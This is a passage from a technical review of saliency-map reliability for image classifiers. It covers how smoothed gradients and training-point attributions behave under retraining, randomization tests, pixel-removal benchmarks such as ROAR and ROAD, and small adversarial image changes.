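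| Architecture | Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in every row, but it stayed low. At the highest overlap, 0.122, the two networks' smoothed maps share about 109 of their 500 brightest pixels, up from about 57 before smoothing.

Some of the increase may come from smoothed maps concentrating their brightest pixels in a smaller part of the image, where chance produces more overlap. Two other effects reduce the measured overlap. Top-k overlap counts a bright spot that moves by a few pixels as a complete miss, and an average over 100 noisy copies still contains sampling error, which differs between the two maps. Comparing two smoothed maps from the same network, made with separate noise, would show how much this error reduces agreement.

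The table has no error bars, and each row compares only one pair of networks. Using more test images would not show how much the result depends on that pair. The training recipes may also differ in the architecture rows, so these rows don't isolate the effect of architecture.

SSIM and overlap sometimes give conflicting results. For Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, smoothing doubled the overlap but left SSIM unchanged. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the test image, raised this pair's overlap from 0.053 to 0.121 but lowered its SSIM from 0.268 to 0.242. The raw gradient maps of these two networks also had a higher SSIM but shared fewer of their brightest pixels than those of the two ResNet-50s trained on different photographs.

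Grad-CAM is another exception. For the ResNet-50s trained on different photographs, smoothing lowered its SSIM from 0.872 to 0.846 but raised its overlap from 0.110 to 0.158. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM values to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns, and the drop to cases where smoothing visibly changed one map but not the other. The high values may have a simpler explanation. Ye and Farnia display Grad-CAM as a coloured heatmap laid over the photograph, and their SSIM settings provide for colour images. If they compared these overlays, the shared photograph would raise the score whatever the heatmaps showed.

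Ye and Farnia also found that SSIM and overlap improved most at a particular noise level, while the plain distance between maps kept falling as they added noise. A researcher who chose the noise level by distance alone might therefore add too much noise.

### Random starts and batch order

Networks trained on exactly the same photographs also produce different maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each of several networks, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the training batches. For each test image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and a map $\sigma$ of each pixel's standard deviation. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

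$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

Making all the maps fainter by the same factor does not change the ratio. The table gives averages over test images from CIFAR-10 and from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Map | CIFAR-10: VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Imagenette: VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
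| Integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

For input gradients, the part of the map that varies between networks is about twice as large as the part they share. One can convert this into the agreement between two networks. If their deviations from the average map are independent, the cosine between their maps is typically about

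$$r = \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2},$$

which is 0.26 for an SNR of 0.59. (With only 30 networks, the measured SNR of pure noise would be about 0.18 instead of 0, so the true values are slightly lower.) Maps for images that the networks classified well were no steadier than the others, so a good prediction does not indicate a reliable map.

The table provides only mixed support for noise averaging. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, so the comparison is with the row above it, not with the raw gradient. Smoothing helped on CIFAR-10, especially for ResNet-101. On Imagenette it made no clear difference for two networks, and the third had a lower ratio with smoothing. To save computation, they used 10% of the validation images for integrated gradients and only 50 images for SmoothGrad, so small differences between these rows mean little. Still, the results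 show that smoothed maps can vary greatly from one training run to the next.

Most of this variation may come from batch order and other randomness during training, although Woerl and colleagues call all of it initialization noise for simplicity. In a separate experiment with ResNet-18, they gave every network the same starting weights, and the average ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830. Sharing the starting weights removes variation between networks, but it also adds effects specific to those weights to the average map. With both effects included, the two ratios imply that the starting weights account for only about an eighth of the variance. This is a rough estimate from averages over many images, but it suggests that fixing the initialization does little to make a map reproducible.

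They also trained 20 small networks of each design on Fashion-MNIST to find out which designs make maps vary most. Wider layers raised the ratio, while added depth lowered it. ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, lowered it sharply. But jumps at the ReLU's corner do not seem to be the main cause of the variation, because the VGG-19 on Imagenette used a smooth substitute for the ReLU and still had a ratio of only 0.59. If so, rounding off corners by adding noise to the image would leave much of the variation in place.

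### Averaging over inputs and averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues propose averaging the maps of many separately trained networks. Averages over $K$ networks agree with each other much better than single maps do. If two single networks have a typical agreement of $r$, two separate averages of $K$ networks have a typical agreement of

$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\, r}.$$

For $r = 0.26$, averaging 30 networks raises the agreement to 0.91.

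Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image and averaging them over separately trained networks remove different kinds of variation. Suppose one network recognises zebras only by a pixel on the head and another only by a pixel on the legs, with gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. If both networks are linear, averaging over noisy copies changes neither map. Averaging the two networks gives $(1, 1)$, which correctly indicates that both the head and the legs help to identify zebras. But neither network uses both, so this map would mislead someone trying to explain a mistake made by the first network.

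Averaging gradients over inputs removes fluctuations within one network, but the result describes a smoothed version of that network. Averaging over networks avoids this bias because every gradient is computed at the original photograph, and it gives the exact gradient of the networks' average logit. That gradient still reflects anything all the networks share, including their architecture, training recipe and any spurious features in the data.

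The methods also need very different amounts of computation. SmoothGrad takes 50 or 100 gradient computations per image and no training. Ye and Farnia needed up to 12 hours on four graphics cards to train one ResNet-50 on 500,000 photographs, so training 30 such networks could take up to 15 days. Once trained, the networks can explain any number of test images, with each network computing one gradient per image.

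The representer division survives this averaging. If every network meets the theorem's conditions,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \nabla_x s_c^{(k)}(x) = \sum_i \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \alpha_{ic}^{(k)} J_k(x)^\top f_i^{(k)},$$

where $k$ labels the networks. Averaging each training image's map over the networks therefore gives parts that add up to the averaged gradient. Each network would need its own refitted last layer.

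### Medical images and coarser summaries

Instability matters most when someone uses a map to learn where something is. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps on two large public radiology image collections, examining consistency between networks of the same architecture and between different architectures. According to Ye and Farnia's summary, most methods failed. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation model to locate an abnormality, because such a model learns the location directly.

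Coarser summaries may be more reproducible than pixel maps. When *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* repeated its ranking of image blocks with models trained from other random seeds, most correlations between models remained highly stable for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. So changing the seed can change individual maps without changing a conclusion about which regions matter across a dataset. The maps of one zebra and one moose are individual maps, so they could still change with the seed.

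### Do the same training images stay at the top?

Retraining can change every ingredient of a training-point map, and also the ranking that decides which maps to draw.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, compared rankings of training images between networks that differed only in initialization, in data order or in batch size. They used two small tasks, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s (MNIST) and handwritten As from Bs (CoMNIST), with about 1,000 training images or fewer. For each of 200 test images, they measured what percentage of the top tenth of training images stayed in the top tenth, which would be 10% by chance. One of the methods they tested, TracIn, adds up the dot products of the training and test images' loss gradients at several points during training.

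| Score | MNIST, new start | MNIST, new order | CoMNIST, new start | CoMNIST, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values | 62% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 56% | 79% | 63% | 70% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 33% | 27% | 32% |
| Removing the image and retraining | 19% | 17% | 12% | 10% |

Representer values were among the most stable scores, but the use of two-class tasks raises their measured stability. When the features come from ReLUs, a training image's class fixes the sign of its representer value. Two networks that agreed only on these signs would share 20% of their top tenth and have a rank correlation of 0.75. The rank correlations measured after a new start, 0.91 and 0.90, are therefore weaker evidence of stability than they appear. With many classes and a list of only four images, the list has more room to change.

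A stable ranking can also be uninformative. The static lists that Sui and colleagues reported could stay the same after retraining just because the same photographs remain hard to classify. Karthikeyan and Søgaard checked usefulness by adding a small trigger to some training images and giving them the wrong label. A useful method should rank these altered images highly for test images with the trigger. Representer values averaged over 20 networks identified the altered images on MNIST but still failed to do so on CoMNIST.

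In the bottom row of the table, the images whose removal mattered most for one network were hardly more likely than chance to matter most for another. This is a more basic problem, because removing an image and retraining is the usual standard for judging influence scores. The effects of removal are tiny in such easy tasks, which probably makes them harder to reproduce. Still, deleting an image because its removal helped one network may not help the next.

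Averaging over networks helped here too. When representer values were averaged within each of two separate groups of 20 networks, the two sets of averages shared 93% of their top tenth on MNIST and 83% on CoMNIST. On CoMNIST, the correlation rose from 0.50 between single networks to 0.94 between the group averages. The formula for $r_K$ predicts 0.95, so the differences between networks behave much like independent noise. Averaging did not help influence functions, whose scores were almost uncorrelated between single networks.

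Later work confirms how sensitive these scores are. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping the positions of two images of the digit 1 in the training order between runs. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

Panda and colleagues argue that influence should be a comparison between two distributions of training runs, one with the image and one without. Comparing only the averages can miss a difference that matters. Removing one image might change accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another changes it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who trains once will probably notice only the first. Panda and colleagues measure how easily a statistical test can tell the two distributions apart.

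The method estimates these distributions from the successive steps of a single run, which avoids hundreds of retrainings. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, trained with three seeds, its scores varied 64% less than those of a method based on average gradient similarity. However, the method keeps the largest value over many thresholds, which tends to push scores away from zero. This may explain part of the improvement, because the measure of variation divides by the size of the average score.

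*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) likewise aims to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs depends on the data. It identifies training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. Applied to saliency, this approach would estimate how a photograph changes the whole range of maps that training could produce, instead of one network's map.

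Grouping training examples makes attribution somewhat more stable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared attribution across seeds and checkpoints for tabular models trained on synthetic tasks. On its stability score, influence functions rose from 0.85 for single tasks to 0.91 for groups of tasks generated in the same way. Similarity between internal representations, the closest of its methods to representer values, rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found the opposite order of stability, so a method's stability on one kind of model may not carry over to another. According to the paper, two methods can also each be reproducible and still identify different examples as important.

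### A steady total with changing parts

The individual training-point maps can change a lot while their sum stays nearly the same. Suppose two zebra photographs, P and Q, have similar features, so $J^\top f_i$ is nearly the same picture $M$ for both. With the earlier 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.001$, a photograph's weight is its prediction error divided by 100. Suppose also that one network gives P a zebra probability of 0.40 and Q a probability of 0.90, and a second network swaps these probabilities.

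| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P's map | 0.006 M | 0.001 M |
| Q's map | 0.001 M | 0.006 M |
| Sum | 0.007 M | 0.007 M |

The sum is the same in both networks, but P's map is six times as bright in the first as in the second. Someone who plotted only the top map would attribute the saliency to P in one network and to Q in the other. The tiny probability gaps that set the weights after a refit can make this disagreement worse.

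*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar pattern without retraining, among features of a language model's behaviour rather than training images. It fitted weights for 75 such features, using different samples of 2,000 test prompts. The weight vectors pointed in broadly the same direction, with cosines of about 0.8, but the five highest-ranked features varied considerably, with an overlap between 0.25 and 0.67.

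For P and Q, the remedy is to add up the maps of similar photographs before interpreting them. The combined map for all photographs of zebras in grass may be reproducible even when the map for any single photograph is not. Adding maps would not help if the Jacobian changes between training runs, because then the individual maps and their total all change. The low agreement between raw gradients suggests that this happens in most deep networks.

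### Measuring the stability of the parts

None of these studies measured how stable training-point maps are under retraining. They cover either the whole gradient or the ranking of training images. Bacha and George describe their smoothed training-image maps as generally robust, but they did not base that judgment on retraining. They acknowledge that the grain in these maps might reflect real features of the network.

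Ye and Farnia's design trains networks on disjoint sets, so each photograph would have a map from only one network, with no second map to compare it to. A suitable experiment would train perhaps ten networks on the same photographs with different starting weights and batch orders, then refit each last layer with the same penalty. The maps would be comparable even though the hidden units of different networks do not correspond, because each map lies on the pixels of the test image, and reordering or rotating the features leaves $J^\top f_i$ unchanged.

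The training images should be the same for every network and chosen before anyone looks at the rankings. For each training image P, the cosine between its maps in different networks would measure how stable its pattern is, and comparing the maps' lengths would show whether its share is stable too. The natural control is another training image Q of the same class. If P's map in one network resembles Q's map in another as much as it resembles P's own map there, the stable part of P's map reflects the class rather than P specifically.

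## What randomization, pixel removal and adversarial tests show about smoothed gradients

A map can be stable under retraining and still show nothing about what the network learned, so researchers have also tested saliency maps by destroying what the network learned, deleting the pixels the map ranks highest, and altering the photograph slightly. SmoothGrad does well in some versions of these tests and very badly in others, and much of the difference comes from how the tests work.

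### Replacing what the network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two randomization tests. One replaces the trained weights with random values, block by block from the output layer down, and compares each new map with the original. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it fits more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

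The raw gradient changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed when the weights were random. SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were random, but the result for random weights is less clear. The paper's summary lists the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. According to the summary, maps from the methods that neither clearly passed nor clearly failed can look unchanged to the eye even though their pixel rankings differ. By elimination, these methods include SmoothGrad. With integrated gradients, for example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once with signed values, but not with absolute values.

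An untrained network's gradient map can show a recognisable picture because the network's architecture responds to edges. The paper demonstrates this with a network that slides one random filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at edges, so the edges appear in the map.

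Noise averaging does not remove this effect, because the share of noisy copies that activate each ReLU also changes at edges. For a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, with a noise level of 0.1, the share is 0.5 in a flat area, 0.64 at a brightness step of 0.05 and 0.98 at a step of 0.3. Stronger edges therefore stand out more in the smoothed map, which could make it look more like a drawing of the object even though the network has learned nothing.

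Passing both tests doesn't show that a map marks the right pixels. Suppose a program computes the raw gradient and then turns the resulting map upside down. Its maps change whenever the gradient changes, so it passes too, but it marks the wrong pixels. Input gradients also passed both tests, yet they highlighted the empty blocks in BlockMNIST.

Failing the label test doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful either. A network that memorises shuffled labels for handwritten digits still has to tell the digits apart, and it probably does so by their strokes. A faithful map of that network would highlight the strokes too, so it would resemble the map of a network trained on the correct labels.

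### Maps that are the same for every class

A map can also depend on the weights but not on the class it is supposed to explain. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found in *There and Back Again* that the features in networks trained on ImageNet and Pascal VOC become less class-specific toward the input layer. They propose measuring a saliency method's class sensitivity directly, in addition to randomizing weights.

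Individual training-point maps do badly by this standard. Each one is $\alpha_{ic}\, J(x)^\top f_i$, which depends on the class $c$ only through the representer weight $\alpha_{ic}$, a single number. A training photograph's map for "zebra" is therefore the same as its map for "moose", except at a different strength and perhaps with the signs reversed. If the display takes absolute values and scales each map to its own maximum, the two are identical. Smoothing doesn't help, because it changes only the Jacobian, which doesn't depend on the class.

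The full gradient depends on the class because each class weights the training images differently. However, the weight vectors of all classes sum to zero under the representer theorem, so with two classes, one gradient is the negative of the other and their absolute values give the same saliency map.

### Deleting the top pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps find the informative pixels. Its procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make the new network less accurate.

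The network is retrained after pixels are removed because photographs full of blank pixels are unlike anything it has seen. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were deleted at random, a ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified 0.5% of them correctly. A ResNet-50 retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs. Without retraining, most of the loss in accuracy would therefore have come from the images being unfamiliar.

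Hooker and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies, along with its variance form, VarGrad, and squared SmoothGrad, which averages the squared gradients. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101), where lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method. On intact photographs, the networks reached 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101.

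| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, 50% deleted | Birdsnap, 90% deleted | Food-101, 50% deleted | Food-101, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.1 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 56.3 | 44.3 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 33.0 | 12.4 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 33.2 | 9.2 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

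SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient and much worse than random deletion. On Food-101, deleting the 90% of pixels it ranked highest reduced accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The squared and variance forms, which use the same noisy gradients, did far better than any other ranking in the table.

In a companion experiment that helps explain SmoothGrad's result, Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest. Keeping only the top tenth gave 83.3% accuracy on Food-101, while keeping a random tenth gave 68.1%. Deleting the top 90% leaves only the bottom tenth, which gave 83.1%. So the top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking were about equally informative, and both were much more informative than random pixels.

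The likely reason is that the ranking used signed values, which put the pixels with the most negative gradients in the bottom tenth, even though they affect the score as much as the pixels with the most positive gradients. If so, the result is mainly a reason not to rank pixels by signed value, rather than evidence that SmoothGrad highlights useless pixels. Signs don't explain the whole difference, though. When Hooker and colleagues squared single gradients without averaging, the ranking was only slightly better than random, so most of the advantage of squared SmoothGrad comes from combining squaring with noise.

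ROAR has two other limits. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The retrained network also differs from the one that produced the maps, so it may learn to use pixels that the original did not use.

### The shape of the hole

Retraining also introduces a problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A perfect map would mark the object, and deleting those pixels would leave a hole on the correct side. The retrained network could infer the answer from the hole, so ROAR would give the perfect map a bad score.

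Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the positions of deleted pixels reveal about an image's class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks showing which pixels had been deleted. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% on the full images. A second explanation for SmoothGrad's poor ROAR scores is therefore that its masks reveal the class.

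To hide which pixels they had deleted, Rong and colleagues replaced each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for those that share a side and 1/12 for diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. A network trained to spot the deleted pixels made far more mistakes with this filling than with a fixed colour.

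The ranking of smoothed integrated gradients depended on how removed pixels were filled. With a fixed colour, they ranked last among four versions of integrated gradients when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were removed first. With the new filling, they ranked best in both orders, and the squared and variance forms fell below unsmoothed integrated gradients. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 with the fixed colour to 0.61 with the new filling.

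These comparisons smoothed integrated gradients instead of the raw gradient and deleted at most half of the pixels, so they don't directly overturn the table above. The squared and variance forms also did worse than plain integrated gradients when the fixed colour replaced the deleted pixels, unlike in Hooker and colleagues' experiments on larger photographs. So the ranking of these methods depends on the dataset and on how the deleted pixels are filled.

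Retraining also mattered less when the holes were less conspicuous. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when removal started with the most important pixels and 0.94 when it started with the least important. Rong and colleagues call the version without retraining ROAD, for remove and debias. It took less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

### A preference for blurry maps

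Better filling doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) showed that both tests favour deletions in large patches. It compared two kinds of random deletion, neither of which used any information about the network, on photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy was 71% after deleting half of the pixels at scattered positions, but 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

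They then blurred existing maps. The blur had access only to the finished map, so by the data processing inequality it could not add information about the network. Gaussian blur nevertheless improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Among unblurred maps, smoother masks were associated with lower accuracy after retraining, and a straight-line fit explained 82% to 95% of the variation. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports that smoothing one attribution method's maps improved its ROAR result on CIFAR-10.

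Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared and variance forms appeared to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted more widely scattered pixels. Some of the large fall in accuracy may therefore come from the shape of the deleted area, which weakens the case for these two forms.

But a better score after blurring can reflect a real improvement in the map. If importance varies gradually across an object and the map is grainy, averaging neighbouring pixels can improve the ranking without adding information, much as averaging repeated measurements does. The argument about information also doesn't apply to SmoothGrad, which computes new gradients from the network instead of processing a finished map. A useful control would be a random map blurred until its masks are as smooth as those of the method being tested, and only an advantage over that control would count in the method's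 favour.

None of these experiments tested a vision transformer or a language model. Song and colleagues expect that the bias may take a different form in text, where a gap can't be filled from neighbouring pixels. The 2026 results change how to read the older scores for image classifiers, but they don't establish whether SmoothGrad works for newer kinds of network.

### Dividing a squared map among training images

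Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad give up the exact division among training images, but one can restore the sum by multiplying each contribution by the total instead of by itself. If $g$ is the full gradient at a pixel and $g_i$ is the part from training image $i$, then $g^2 = \sum_i g_i\, g$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_z[g^2] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_z[g_i\, g], \qquad \operatorname{Var}_z(g) = \sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_z(g_i, g).$$

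Suppose two training images contribute 2 and −1 to a pixel's gradient on one noisy copy, and 4 and −3 on another. The total is 1 on both copies, and the shares of its average square are 3 and −2, which add up to 1. Each share now depends on all the other training images through $g$, and it can be negative even though the average square never is. It measures how closely an image's contribution follows the total as the noise varies, rather than how much the image contributed to the gradient, so it is harder to interpret as a saliency map.

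### Small changes that alter the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for invisible changes to a photograph that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested raw gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convolutional network classified correctly.

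Even randomly moving every pixel value up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 255 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. However, random changes didn't alter the maps' overall shape much, so the low overlap exaggerates how different they look. Deliberate changes of the same size could move the brightest region to a different part of the picture, in one case from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients, which average over many versions of the image as SmoothGrad does, were the hardest to manipulate, but the study didn't include SmoothGrad itself.

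Deliberate changes are much more effective than random ones because an image has so many pixels. Consider a unit that weights 150,000 pixel values equally, with a weight vector of length 1. If each value randomly rises or falls by 0.001, the changes mostly cancel and the unit's input moves by about 0.001. If all the changes push the input in the same direction, it moves by 0.39, which is enough to switch many ReLUs on or off.

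*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) relates changes in the gradient to the curvature of the surface formed by all images with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if it turns sharply between two nearby images on the surface, the surface must be strongly curved between them. The corners of ReLUs make the curvature unlimited. The paper replaces each ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus function $\ln(1+e^{\beta a})/\beta$, where $a$ is the unit's input and a smaller $\beta$ gives a rounder corner. The paper's upper limit on how far the gradient can turn is proportional to $\beta$.

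Noise averaging rounds a single ReLU in much the same way as softplus does. The slope of a softplus changes at a rate of at most $\beta/4$, and the slope of a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU whose weight vector has length 1 changes at a rate of at most $0.4/\sigma$. The two limits are equal when $\beta = 1.6/\sigma$, so a noise level of 0.15 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 11. The comparison is exact only for a single unit, because noise added to a deep network's input image is distorted before it reaches the later units and doesn't round each of them by the same amount.

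Ghorbani and colleagues point out, however, that when a small change to an image alters its raw gradient map, both maps are correct, because the network's sensitivities differ between the two images. A smoothed map that stays the same may therefore hide a real weakness of the network.

### What noise can guarantee

The bound on how fast a smoothed gradient can change doesn't show that the most salient pixels stay the same. Scoring each pixel by the fraction of noisy copies in which it is in the top tenth of the gradient map can guarantee part of the ranking. Like squaring, this gives up additivity, but it limits the influence of any single copy.

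For any yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ under Gaussian noise, moving the image by a distance $h$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $h/\sigma$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for every network, however abruptly its gradient changes. Suppose one pixel gets 90% of the votes and another gets 50%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, their order can't change until $h$ reaches half of $1.28\,\sigma$, which is 0.096 when $\sigma$ is 0.15.

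For a photograph with 150,000 values, a distance of 0.096 means changing each value by about a sixteenth of one brightness level. The changes of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues studied move the image more than 100 times as far. More noise would extend the guarantee proportionally but make the map less faithful. Because the guarantee covers the worst network and the worst direction, the actual map may be far more stable than the guarantee implies, but only experiments can show that.

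### Running the tests on training-point maps

Ghorbani and colleagues found that rankings of training images are fragile too. They trained the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers and used influence functions to rank the 1,000 training images. After a deliberate change of 8 brightness levels to the test image, only 2 of the top 5 training images stayed in the top 5 on average, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. After random changes of about 10 levels, the rank correlation was still 0.8. In one case, a deliberate change made the network more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to roses.

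Representer values also use only the last layer, so the same kind of change could alter which training-point maps a researcher draws. They may be less fragile because they don't involve the inverse Hessian, which can greatly amplify small changes in the features. A direct test would apply small changes to the test image and recompute the list of top training images, their individual maps and the full gradient. If the top four training images changed while the predicted class and the full map stayed the same, that would count against the method. An unchanged list would be weaker evidence for it, since Sui and colleagues found that representer lists hardly differ even between different photographs of one class.

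A randomization test would replace the feature extractor's weights with random ones, refit the last layer and draw the maps again. This could check the observation by Yeh and colleagues about clear animals and cluttered backgrounds. If photographs that show an animal clearly still had maps concentrated on the animal in the test image, the pattern would come from the architecture or the picture itself rather than anything the network learned.

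Pixel removal needs a different outcome measure here, because a training-point map explains one training image's share of the score rather than the classifier's accuracy. The test would delete from the test image the pixels that are brightest in training image P's map, fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measure how far P's representer value falls. Unlike the insertion test on training pixels, this requires no training. For comparison, the same measurement should be made after deleting a region of the same shape elsewhere in the test image, and after deleting the pixels that are brightest in the map of another training image, Q, of the same class. If deleting Q's pixels lowers P's value just as much, P's map doesn't identify anything specific to P.
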